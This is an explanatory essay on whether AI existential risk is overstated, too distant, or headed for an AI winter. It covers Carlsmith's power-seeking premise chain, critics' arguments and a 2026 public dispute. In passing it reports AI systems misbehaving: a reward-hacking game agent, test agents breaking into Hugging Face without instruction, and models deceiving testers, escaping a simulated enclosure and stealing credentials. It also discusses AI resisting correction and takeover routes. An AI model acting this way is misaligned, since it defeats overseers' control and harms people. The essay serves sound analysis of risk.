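# Is AI existential risk overstated, distant, or about to be overtaken by another AI winter?

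## Three doubts about AI existential risk and how they differ

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. This includes permanent loss of control to AI systems, even if everyone survives, but not a disaster from which civilisation can recover, however many people it kills. The Brookings commentary *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) traces part of the worry to 1965, when the computer scientist I. J. Good described a machine that could design better machines and far exceed human intelligence. The worry reached a wide public in May 2023, when hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement that listed extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

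Sceptics raise three doubts. The exaggeration claim is that the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe is much lower than its proponents say. The distance claim is that dangerous AI is too far off to justify much effort now, whatever its eventual risk. The winter claim is that, before dangerous systems exist, AI funding will collapse, much as it did in the mid-1970s and late 1980s, and progress will stall for years. People often make all three claims together, although evidence for one may have no bearing on the others.

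### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled humans across most cognitive work, but writers set the threshold differently. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report he wrote at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith (2021) lists several senses of the term, including "you know, the big AI thing". He prefers a demanding one, in which unaided machines can do roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers. Superintelligence is a further step, AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. The notion owes much to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

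An AI agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as a browser or a code interpreter. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. In a small example from Brookings, developers trained an agent to play a racing game by rewarding it for points, and it learned to go round in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race.

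An AI winter is a period of years in which funding for AI research and interest in it fall steeply after unmet promises. A bubble exists when asset prices and investment far exceed what later earnings can support, and it can burst without causing an AI winter. The Hindustan Times' *Reading the tea leaves on a bubble in the AI space* (2026) notes that railways and the internet both went through bubbles before most of their economic value arrived.

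### The argument as a chain of premises

Carlsmith's report is a good worked example because he gives numerical estimates. He considers systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power (science, strategy, engineering, persuasion), make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans. He calls these APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems.

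People fear such systems because an agent can usually achieve more of whatever it wants if it has more money and computing power and nobody can switch it off. An agent with faulty goals therefore has a motive to gain power and to stop people from correcting it. Carlsmith contrasts this with a nuclear accident, where the contamination is hard to clean up but does not try to escape the clean-up.

From there the argument runs through six premises. Each probability assumes that all the earlier premises are true, and 2070 is the deadline throughout.

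| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | Running product | Doubt that bears on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | Distance, winter |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | Exaggeration |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% | Exaggeration |
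| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | Exaggeration |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | Exaggeration |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | Exaggeration |

Carlsmith's overall estimate is about 5%, which he asks readers to treat as tentative. When he tried low and high probabilities for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he added a note raising the overall estimate to more than 10%, but he didn't give new figures for the separate premises.

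Others have applied their own probabilities to the argument and reached very different results. Rohin Shah, in the *Alignment Newsletter*, got 3%, then about 4% on reflection. His figure was below 5% mainly because he was more hopeful about remedies. Nate Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, got 77% from a shorter version with three premises. The 5% is therefore a subjective estimate, but the chain of premises is useful because a critic has to say which number is wrong.

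### Where each doubt strikes

The exaggeration claim concerns premises 2 to 6. Carlsmith's figures imply a 7.9% chance of catastrophe if APS systems become feasible by 2070 (premise 1). Someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated believes this conditional figure should be much lower. Halving the probabilities of premises 3 and 5, from 40% to 20% each, cuts the overall estimate, which includes premise 1, from 5.1% to 1.3%.

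Carlsmith's own doubts suggest reasons for such cuts. Specialised systems with no understanding of their wider situation might do most of the valuable work, which would weaken premise 2. Training that selects strongly against visible power-seeking might remove much of the problem (premise 3). Early failures would give warning, and companies have strong reasons to avoid trillion-dollar accidents (premise 4). A trillion dollars of damage is also only about six Hurricane Katrinas, well short of the end of human control (premise 5). David Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* disputes the idea behind premises 3 and 4, that agents with a wide variety of goals will seek power, and raises five challenges to the mathematical results others have offered in support of it. Some of these steps can be tested against evidence as well as argued about. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential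 Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023), for example, lists among its preconditions that some systems will be able to distinguish training from use.

A sceptic who wants to go far below 1% meets a further difficulty, which *Probing the Improbable* (2008) describes. A tiny estimate is only as good as the argument behind it. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then:

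P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not-A) × P(not-A)

Suppose a study estimates the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion, but its argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. If the chance of catastrophe given a flaw is also one in a thousand, the total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the study's estimate. The same calculation applies to AI. A critic who calculates a 0.01% risk, but sees a 10% chance that their reasoning is wrong and would accept Carlsmith's 5% if it were, ought to believe roughly 0.5%. The critic can still say that Carlsmith's estimate is too high, but by a factor of about 10 rather than 500.

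The distance claim changes the date but not the 7.9%. Lowering premise 1 from 65% to 20% cuts the risk by 2070 to 1.6%, but the rest of the risk remains after that date. Carlsmith says that a later deadline would raise his estimate and that his main arguments don't depend on a particular date. He chose 2070 so that readers would picture themselves or their children alive to see the outcome. Brookings holds the distance view without denying the danger. It calls developing AGI extremely risky until researchers make progress on alignment, but it judges AGI remote and wants most of the effort to go to more urgent harms. It based its judgement that AGI is remote on the models of mid-2025, which newer ones have since replaced. The distance claim also requires that work done now would achieve nothing that later work could not, an assumption that has little to do with dates.

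The winter claim also lowers the probability of premise 1, but because nobody would pay for the systems in time. If the prospect of a winter took that probability from 65% to 40%, the total risk by 2070 would fall to 3.2%. The risk given premise 1 would stay at 7.9%, so a winter would postpone the danger until funding returned. The delay might still do some good. Soares told Carlsmith that he would give humanity much better odds if AGI came after 2070, presumably because people could use the extra years. Any such gain would lower the probabilities of premises 3 to 5.

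None of the three doubts implies another. For example, a researcher can expect AGI within five years and think it harmless, while an investor can expect a crash next year and still believe that what companies build after the recovery will be lethal. But some evidence would support two doubts at once. If larger models stopped performing better, AGI would look further off, and disappointed investors might leave. Since the doubts about distance and winter both lower the probability of premise 1, anyone who holds both has to avoid counting the same delay twice.

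### Does multiplication bias the answer?

Some people who think the risk is high object to the arithmetic. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk, named the problem the multiple stage fallacy. His main complaint, which Jeff Kaufman quotes in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), is that people estimate the probability of a late stage from their present beliefs, when they should first imagine that every earlier stage has happened and revise their beliefs accordingly.

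Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* illustrates this with the forecaster Nate Silver, who divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages. Silver's numbers gave Trump only a 25% chance of clearing the last two stages even if he cleared the first four. But if Trump had cleared four stages, he would plainly have been a stronger candidate than Silver had supposed. Forecasters who miss this set the probabilities of the later stages too low, so the overall probability they get by multiplying is also too low.

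Soares applies the point to Carlsmith. He argues that someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about every step will drift towards 50% on each, which gives 1 in 64 for six steps and 1 in 8 for three. Carlsmith's 5% falls between the two. Soares also uses the method to calculate the chance of survival instead of catastrophe. If survival needs 20 years of preparation, an easy technical problem and a competent research culture, then modest-sounding odds of 50%, 75% and 60%, which are not his own estimates, give humanity a 22.5% chance. Eli Lifland raises a similar worry in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He notes that Carlsmith considers whether people can avoid a catastrophe, when he could have considered whether they can reach a state in which one is extremely unlikely.

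Carlsmith anticipated some of this. His appendix has a three-premise version (65%, 35% and 20%) that also comes to about 5%, though he admits that he was by then used to thinking in six premises. He replied to Soares that some predictions do require many things to happen together, such as lightning striking you while a shark eats you just after you win the lottery, and his report warns that a shorter argument can hide how many things it requires. He grants that his total is a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises is false.

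The number of steps seems to be a minor part of their disagreement. Soares's off-the-cuff estimate is 69% using all six premises and 77% using three, both far above 5%. They disagree more about how hard alignment is and how well the world would respond to early failures.

Sceptics can make the same mistake. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) argues that AGI is distant by multiplying the probabilities of many steps, and concedes that anyone who accepts this structure is almost guaranteed to get a small probability. As a check, the paper applies the same framework to 2100, and its probabilities for the research steps rise substantially. It is reassuring that the method can produce higher estimates, but the check doesn't show whether the 2043 estimates were right.

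### Four kinds of slowdown

People who predict the end of the AI boom tend to treat four separate events as one: a fall in share prices, a funding collapse, a technical plateau and a deliberate slowdown for safety.

A fall in share prices reflects a change in what investors expect to earn. Towards the end of 2026, the Nasdaq Composite index was about 18% below its recent high, according to NDTV Profit's *The AI Trade is Done* (2026), an opinion column. This fall alone does not change any of Carlsmith's six probabilities, because laboratories can keep training models with money they already have. The Week's *Can soaring AI avoid a crash landing?* (2026) cites the writer and investor Ruchir Sharma, who thinks the damage from a burst bubble would be "severe but not permanent" and expects AI to keep advancing as the speculation fades.

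In a funding collapse, investors and lenders stop paying for chips, data centres and research. If that lasts for years, it becomes an AI winter. Persuasion's *An AI Crash Is a Real Possibility* treats whether AI will transform society as a separate question, and discusses only whether AI companies can raise revenue fast enough to pay their bills. They might not, even with a very good product.

AI progress can plateau while money is still plentiful if more data and computing power stop adding much ability. Frank Landymore reports in *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall* that Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, sees a clear possibility of such a plateau, though he calls it the minority scenario. Bengio thinks it could set off a financial crash because investors are counting on steady advances. Losing funding can also slow research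 that depends on enormous computing budgets.

In a deliberate slowdown, companies or governments hold back AI systems that they could build and afford. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, asked for one in March 2023 in an open letter that urged laboratories to "pause giant AI experiments". Carlsmith, in his exchange with Soares, imagined a far harsher version, with research bans and intense international coordination after an AI system had killed 50 million people. People choose such a slowdown because they take the risk seriously, so it is not evidence that the risk is exaggerated. Its effect on the danger depends on how they use the time.

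The standard reply to the winter claim is that AI now has too much money, talent and national-security interest behind it for a winter to happen. On this view, investors have too much at stake to walk away, skilled researchers will keep finding improvements, and governments that want AI for military reasons will pay if the markets will not. Persuasion describes the build-out as the largest capital project in history, costing more than the Manhattan Project, the Interstate Highway System and the Apollo programme together, and Landymore cites a Morgan Stanley projection of $2.9 trillion for data centres by 2028. The claim still needs testing, because past spending does not guarantee future spending, and the $570 billion of new debt that Persuasion counts for 2026 alone could as easily cause a collapse as prevent one. Support might also shrink unevenly. A government could keep a few military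 programmes and cut the rest, and researchers who stayed in the field could do little of today's large-scale work without enough computers.

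## Arguments that the danger is exaggerated

Critics have mostly argued against AI existential risk in newspapers, interviews and blog posts, where they seldom state their premises. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) supplied the premises for three common arguments. They gave each argument a plausible form without attributing it to any one critic, and concluded that none is a compelling reason to dismiss the risk. They mostly use "existential risk" to mean extinction, so their conclusions don't always apply to a permanent loss of control.

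### Distraction

The distraction argument is that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm AI already does, such as biased decisions, misinformation and invasions of privacy. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru sees the talk as a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies. Thorstad, in a 2024 blog post, added that politicians use it to hide their failure to deal with present problems. In outline:

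1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, lets companies turn public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts people from the harms of today's AI.
3. Therefore it distracts people from those harms.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but Swoboda and colleagues find little support for the first premise. Investment in generative AI soared after 2022, but they think ChatGPT explains both the investment and the worry. Tobacco and energy executives also dominated policy debates, usually by playing risks down. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills against deepfakes and vetoed the one about catastrophic risks.

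The second premise rests on an unstated assumption that attention is fixed, so that one problem can gain it only at another's expense. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis by Erich Grunewald, who found that interest in AI ethics held steady or grew while extinction was in the news. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) also found no distraction in their survey experiments. Some trade-off is still possible, because cleaning biased data may do nothing about a system that seeks power.

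Even if this argument is sound, it does not show that the danger is exaggerated. It concerns what people should work on, and a 5% risk of extinction remains 5% however badly discussing it affects policy. Concluding that extinction deserves little attention requires a separate argument that it is improbable.

### Human frailty

A second group of critics says people are the problem. The roboticist Noel Sharkey blames "the natural stupidity of believing the hype", and others point to reckless developers, malicious users and weak regulators.

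1. AI poses an existential risk only in combination with human frailty, meaning ordinary limits such as ignorance, bias, selfishness and poor collective decisions.
2. If so, people can reduce the risk by reducing the relevant frailties.
3. They have good reasons to do that anyway.
4. If both of these things are true, there is little need to spend much on scenarios in which a superintelligence takes over.
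5. Therefore there is little need to spend much on them.

Premise 4 is the weak point because it assumes that society must choose between the two kinds of work, or at least that it can find the relevant vulnerabilities without studying takeover. The second assumption looks wrong, because somebody has to work out what an AI system might do before anyone can decide whether a company is reckless in letting it run its own research.

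Swoboda and colleagues also question premise 1. Several researchers might each work carefully, with the danger arising only when their results are combined. A defender could call combining them carelessly a frailty too, but then every technological accident would come from frailty, and the advice to reduce it would offer no practical guidance. They add that people may not be able to overcome their limits well enough. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, two of the best-known AI scientists, disagree so widely about the danger that at least one of them must be fundamentally wrong.

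The first premise is probably close to the truth, and many people who fear AI would accept it. They usually complain that companies are racing each other, which is a clear example of collective frailty. They disagree with the critics about whether anyone will fix it.

### Checkpoints

The psychologist Steven Pinker gave a short version of the third argument in 2018. Faced with an imaginary doomsday computer, he wrote, the answer is "straightforward: don't build one." Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice what was happening and turn the computers off. (By 2023 he was himself calling AI an existential risk, though mainly because of malicious users.)

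1. A superintelligence could threaten humanity only after several steps: people would have to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, let it reach weapons of mass destruction, and fail to switch it off.
2. At each step people have an opportunity to intervene.
3. Therefore people can prevent the catastrophe.

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues give a much fuller version in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay in the magazine *Noema*. They grant for the sake of argument that superintelligence is possible and ask how it could kill everyone. They argue that greater intelligence is not enough. In the Late Devonian period, the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and helped to wipe out three-quarters of all species, though many of those species were presumably more intelligent than plants. One species destroys another by competing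 for resources, by hunting or over-consumption, or by changing the climate or habitat, so they examine each of these routes in turn.

The essay argues that competition between AI and people is unlikely because AI depends on people for its energy, chips and networks. AI could do without us only if machines ran the mines, shipping, power stations, chip factories, data-centre construction and cable-laying, along with the supply chains between them. That would take a long time because robotics advances more slowly than software. Until then, a superintelligence would have reason to protect people, much as people have reason to protect the plants that make their oxygen. To hunt people to extinction, an AI would need control of weapons of mass destruction, and governments could refuse to build autonomous ones. As for the climate, AI's emissions were a small share of the total in 2023, and people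 decide how many data centres to build. In case an AI tricks people into doing these things for it, the essay proposes training the public and building tools against manipulation, as companies already do against phishing.

Swoboda and colleagues reply by distinguishing checkpoints before a superintelligence exists from those after, which they think are nearly worthless. A system that plans and persuades far better than people could make money on financial markets, get weapons by hacking and copy itself to other machines before anyone tried to shut it down. This reply assumes that the system already meets the full definition of superintelligence. A critic could answer that real systems will arrive with uneven abilities, and that people will see clumsy attempts at such actions before competent ones.

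The earlier checkpoint is more promising, but it relies on two unstated assumptions: that people will recognise a dangerous system before they finish it, and that rivals will agree to stop. New abilities have surprised developers before, and no leading laboratory joined the six-month pause the Future of Life Institute requested in 2023. The position had shifted somewhat by September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress. The heads of OpenAI and xAI publicly supported him, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI*, though agreeing in public is much easier than stopping.

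Showing that the danger is exaggerated requires showing that people probably will prevent a catastrophe, not just that they can. The people who asked for the pause already believed that humanity could still prevent one, or they would not have asked. An AI that depends on people has a reason to wait, but this protects them only until the automation is complete. It protects them even less under the wider definition of existential risk, because a superintelligence that kept people alive to run its power stations could still have taken permanent control.

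Richards and colleagues also compare the worry to Pascal's wager, in which an infinitely bad outcome outweighs everything else, however improbable it is. They are right that policy shouldn't be based on infinite losses. But the comparison works only if the probability is tiny, and Carlsmith's estimate of 5% would justify a large effort even if the loss were finite.

### AI as a normal technology

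Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, offer a more general theory of why catastrophe is unlikely. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades and stayed under human control. They later clarified that "normal" did not mean trivial or predictable.

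Their first premise is that capability differs from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. Human brains have hardly changed in thousands of years, yet people have become far more powerful by building tools and institutions. AI will add to those tools, so an AI system should be compared with people who have AI, not with people working unaided. On this view, a very capable system gains power only if people give it power.

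People who think the danger is exaggerated also argue that AI systems will be given control over important decisions only slowly. A new method has to be turned into a product, and organisations then have to rearrange their work around it. Factory owners took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because they first had to redesign their factories. Adoption is even slower where mistakes can kill, and there is good reason for caution. When outside researchers tested a widely used hospital tool for predicting sepsis, it missed two-thirds of cases. Skeptics conclude that a system will have to prove reliable on small tasks before anyone trusts it with large ones, and that people will notice most faults along the way.

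Narayanan and Kapoor therefore favour a policy of resilience, which means strengthening society's ability to absorb and correct harm wherever it comes from. A model often lacks the information needed to distinguish a request for a marketing email from a request for a phishing email, so they would put much of the defence in email filters and browsers. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few licensed companies, because that concentrates power and creates single points of failure.

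Their theory makes premise 2 of Carlsmith's chain less likely, since companies would have less reason to build unsupervised strategic agents. It also makes premises 4 and 5 less likely, since people would discover faults while they were still small. Scott Alexander, a blogger who worked on the forecast scenario *AI 2027*, replied on the project's behalf in 2025 that AI was already spreading unusually fast, partly because people start using it at work without waiting for permission. AI companies can also use their own systems for research long before a hospital would accept them, so slow adoption elsewhere would do little to slow AI development.

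Another difficulty is that a system might take power that nobody gave it. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, though nobody had told them to. People noticed and responded, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's expectations better than the idea that AI would defeat humans instantly. But the agents had gained access without first earning anyone's trust.

In November 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and several of the writers behind *AI 2027* published a joint statement in the magazine *Asterisk*. They agreed that AI will remain a normal technology until strong AGI, roughly AI that can do nearly everything the best humans can, and that strong AGI would not be normal if companies built and deployed it in the near future. This suggests that much of the disagreement between the two camps is about when such AI will arrive, and that *AI as Normal Technology* supports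 the claim that the danger is distant at least as much as the claim that it is exaggerated.

### Doubts about runaway intelligence

Many AI takeover scenarios require a system that improves itself until it far surpasses people. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2024), Thorstad disputes the hypothesis that such systems will become more intelligent at an accelerating rate. He considers this an extraordinary claim that needs strong evidence, and he gives several reasons to expect growth to slow instead.

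One argument against rapid growth in AI capabilities is that good ideas become harder to find. By 2014 the computer industry needed about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years or so. Another is that bottlenecks limit progress, because if AI writes code faster but experiments take as long as before, research still has to wait for the experiments. Growth also meets physical limits. And in tasks such as chess, each equal gain in performance has required multiplying the computing power, so intelligence improves more slowly than hardware.

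People who expect AI progress to accelerate accept that research has diminishing returns, but ask how quickly the returns diminish. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson define r as the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency each time total research effort doubles. If AI systems do the research, better software adds to research effort, so each doubling in efficiency takes less time than the last when r is above 1 and more time when r is below 1.

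Even if ideas are getting harder to find, that alone does not rule out accelerating progress. In the chip example, the number of researchers rose 18-fold, or about four doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about twenty times over the same period. Each doubling of researchers therefore came with roughly five doublings of transistors (r ≈ 5). If chips could have designed and made their successors unaided, progress could have sped up even though each advance was harder than the last. But chips need factories, and more transistors do not bring proportionately more intelligence. Thorstad's points about bottlenecks and computing power are therefore stronger than his point about ideas.

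Researchers will have to measure the value of r for AI research. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that internal results had made him more confident that progress could extend into recursive self-improvement, according to Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'*. Outsiders can't easily check such results. Carlsmith's argument doesn't require an intelligence explosion, because APS systems could arrive gradually.

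Pinker's more basic objection to the idea of superintelligence is that intelligence is not a single scale running from animals through humans to an all-knowing machine. He argues that any mechanism solves some problems well and others badly, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that he needs only the ordinary sense of intelligence in which GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3. He says later models will be more intelligent still and will at some point pass humans.

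Alexander seems right that the word is clear enough for the comparison. But his reply does not refute the point about experiments, and a very intelligent system may still have to wait weeks for cells to grow. Pinker continued the exchange on 23 November with *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, in which he distinguishes AI safety from AI doom.

Milton Mueller, who studies technology policy at Georgia Tech, joined several of these doubts together in a 2025 paper in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*. His premises are roughly as follows:

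1. Nobody agrees on what general intelligence is, so nobody can assume that more computing power will produce it.
2. Machines pursue goals that people give them. When one seems to disobey, its instructions contain a flaw that programmers can correct.
3. An AI would need robots, electricity and infrastructure of its own to escape human control.
4. AI is a collection of applications, and existing laws and institutions already govern many of them.

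Mueller concludes that fears for humanity's survival are misplaced and that governments should regulate AI one application at a time. One of his examples is a boat-racing game like the one in the Brookings commentary, where the agent circled for points. He attributes this behavior to a mistake in the scoring and sees no sign that the machine has a will of its own.

People who fear misalignment read the boat example the same way. They worry that designers will make such mistakes in systems too capable to correct easily, which could happen without a machine coming alive. Anyone watching the boat could see what was wrong, but if a system behaved well under observation, programmers would see nothing to fix. Financial Express reports that Anthropic's researchers have seen models deceive people in stress tests, and that one model that had learned to exploit its rewards broke out of a simulated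 enclosure and stole credentials. These controlled tests show that the problem is possible, but not how often it occurs in ordinary use.

The first premise also gives Mueller's argument less support than it needs, because Carlsmith lists particular abilities instead of relying on a definition of AGI. The third premise is stronger, and it is the same obstacle that Richards and colleagues describe.

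### The dispute of September 2026

Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. He wrote on X that both companies were racing to self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

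Evan Hubinger, who led alignment science at Anthropic, backed him publicly within a day. In CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, Hubinger puts the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10% and admits that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. The estimate was his own, not the company's, and he later said the risk from today's models was low.

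Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, published *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) two days after the resignation. He defended Coxon against personal attacks and accepted that people at the companies believe what they say, but he doubted that they know much about the world outside their technical field. Even if machines were superintelligent, wanted to take over and could not be unplugged, he wrote, somebody would still have to explain how that leads to the death of every human, and he had never seen anyone do so with sophistication. He thinks people who predict extinction underrate humanity and know nothing about war.

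Marcus's main target is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Soares. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* identifies three explicit premises in the book: a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity if it wanted to, it would almost surely want something that destroys us as a side effect, and all existing plans to prevent this are doomed. Marcus objects to the first. A review in Lawfare also casts doubt on the other two, treating both the difficulty of alignment and the course of events before the first superhuman system as open questions.

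Defenders of the book offer possible routes to extinction. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, imagines a superintelligence that tricks a person into making and releasing a deadly virus, while Soares suggests that an AI might use an automated laboratory. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also has a doctorate in microbiology, answers that biology doesn't work like that, because order, temperature and environment all have to be right. If such things were easy, he argues, drug design would be easy too. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects that these predictions are too vague to prove or disprove.

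The usual response to Xing's objection is that a beginner who plays a chess program can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will do it. The analogy is partly persuasive, but chess players start with equal pieces, while humanity would start with the laboratories, the armies and the power stations. The objection is therefore a reason to think a quick extinction less likely, though it is a weaker argument against a gradual loss of control. Khlaaf's demand for tests is also fair, but it applies equally to anyone who declares the risk to be zero.

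In *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, an essay for the news site Zeteo, Soares repeated his view that if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI with anything like current techniques, the most likely outcome is that everyone dies. He asked why companies that are so worried don't just stop. Coxon had already described Anthropic's answer, that it must build such AI first because nobody else will act responsibly.

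### Do the warnings serve the industry?

Zeteo paired Soares with the Canadian technology critic Paris Marx, who compared the threat to a film plot and warned readers not to treat the industry as the most trustworthy source on its own technology. The science writer Philip Ball went further in Prospect, arguing that technology companies have spent years cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose creations nobody else can understand, and that they now seem to believe it. Warnings, like boasts, advertise the product's power and make the industry's own staff look like the only experts.

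One argument is that AI companies gain when people think their products are immensely powerful, that warnings of extinction encourage people to think so, and that those who gain from a belief are unreliable judges of whether it is true. The modest conclusion is that the warnings deserve less weight. In conversation, people often go further and conclude that the danger is exaggerated.

The evidence for the first two premises is mixed. Marcus says that whenever somebody predicts the end of the world, investors put in billions more. According to the newsletter Big Technology, the warnings would be a massive failure as marketing, because politicians responded with calls for hearings and pauses just as the companies needed fast growth to justify their valuations and prepare to sell shares. The newsletter adds that people who speak out can gain from podcasts, book deals and jobs with campaign groups.

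The history also suggests that the warnings are not a publicity campaign. Goedecke, in *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, points out that people in this circle have written about the danger since the mid-2000s, long before they were selling chatbots. Marcus could still be right, because his claim is about the effect of the warnings, and sincere people can enrich an industry without meaning to.

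Suppose, though, that the motive were entirely commercial. Bayes' rule shows how much that would matter:

odds after the warning = odds before × P(warning if the danger is serious) ÷ P(warning if it is not)

A listener might think there is a 1% chance that the danger is serious, which is odds of 1 to 99. If staff would speak out 60% of the time when it was serious and 20% of the time when it was not, a warning triples the odds and raises the probability to about 3%. If they would speak out equally often either way, because doing so is profitable, the probability stays at 1%. Proof of a commercial motive therefore returns the listener's estimate to 1%. The estimate would fall below 1% only if warnings were more likely when the danger was not serious.

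Some people who play down the risk also have a stake in the debate. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips used for AI, put the chance that AI destroys the world by 2030 at zero and accused people who warn of the danger of having ulterior motives, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang says there is '0% chance' AI destroys the world*. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who co-wrote the *Noema* essay, is a vice president at Google. Risto Uuk, who helped critique that essay's argument, works for the Future of Life Institute. Nearly everyone in this debate has a possible motive, but a motive doesn't refute a claim. Huang and Hubinger could both be right, since Huang was talking about 2030 and Hubinger about the next ten years.

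The sincere fears of people who work on AI are limited evidence that it is dangerous. Tom's Guide's *How AI 'Could kill us all'* reports that Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, says people close to the technology tend to grow more worried as they become more senior. They may be learning something that outsiders don't know. But people who already feared AI had a reason to join a company that talks about safety, so widespread fear among its staff partly reflects who applied.

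None of those who give a percentage chance of disaster can calculate it. Big Technology calls such percentages guesswork, and Amodei refused to give one. He told CNN that the chance of disaster is very low if the industry and governments choose well, but could be higher than Hubinger's 10% if they choose badly.

Even readers who discount all this testimony can consider the arguments about capability, some of which researchers can test without trusting anyone's motives. The 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Axios adds that to become that dangerous, they would have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown.

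## Arguments that the danger is too distant to act on

Some critics accept that AI could one day threaten humanity and object only to working on the problem now. The best-known version comes from Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who taught at Stanford and built AI systems at Google before joining the Chinese search company Baidu. In February 2015 a journalist asked him about fears that AI might wipe out the human race.

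### Overpopulation on Mars

Splinter's *The case against killer robots* gives Ng's answer in full. He compared trying to stop AI from becoming evil to "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars", which he did not work on either. In a few hundred years, he said, people might have colonised Mars and be dying of pollution there, and somebody might ask how he could fail to care about them. He replied that working on it now would not be productive. Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, quotes the better-known short version: "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars."

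The short version leaves out most of Ng's reasoning. In the original interview he made three separate arguments:

- **The date argument.** Dangerous AI is decades or centuries away. Ng thought it might take hundreds or even thousands of years, because human-level AI would need very different algorithms. Translation programs had already read nearly every text that exists in both English and Chinese, and they still translated far worse than people who had seen a fraction of it.
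- **The futility argument.** Whatever the date, nobody can do useful safety work before the systems exist. Ng said he did not know how to work productively on something so far away.
- **The priorities argument.** Attention is scarce, so nearer harms should come first. Ng worried more that machines would displace workers faster than industrialisation had.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, answered Ng in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* and in an article based on it, *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. In the article, he writes that if astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start on a defence, because nobody could say in advance how long it would take. The right time to start depends on how long the preparations take as well as when the danger arrives.

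Russell also replies that Ng's comparison is misleading. Worrying about overpopulation on Mars sounds absurd partly because nobody is trying to move billions of people there, whereas companies and governments are already putting huge resources into more capable AI. He thinks a fairer comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe, drink or eat there.

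The second reply works well against the joke, but it does not show when dangerous AI will arrive. The asteroid comparison also assumes a known date and a certain collision. Ng could have answered that AI was more like an asteroid that might come in 2069, in 3069 or never. To answer that, Russell's side needs to estimate how likely each of those outcomes is.

### How common the arguments are

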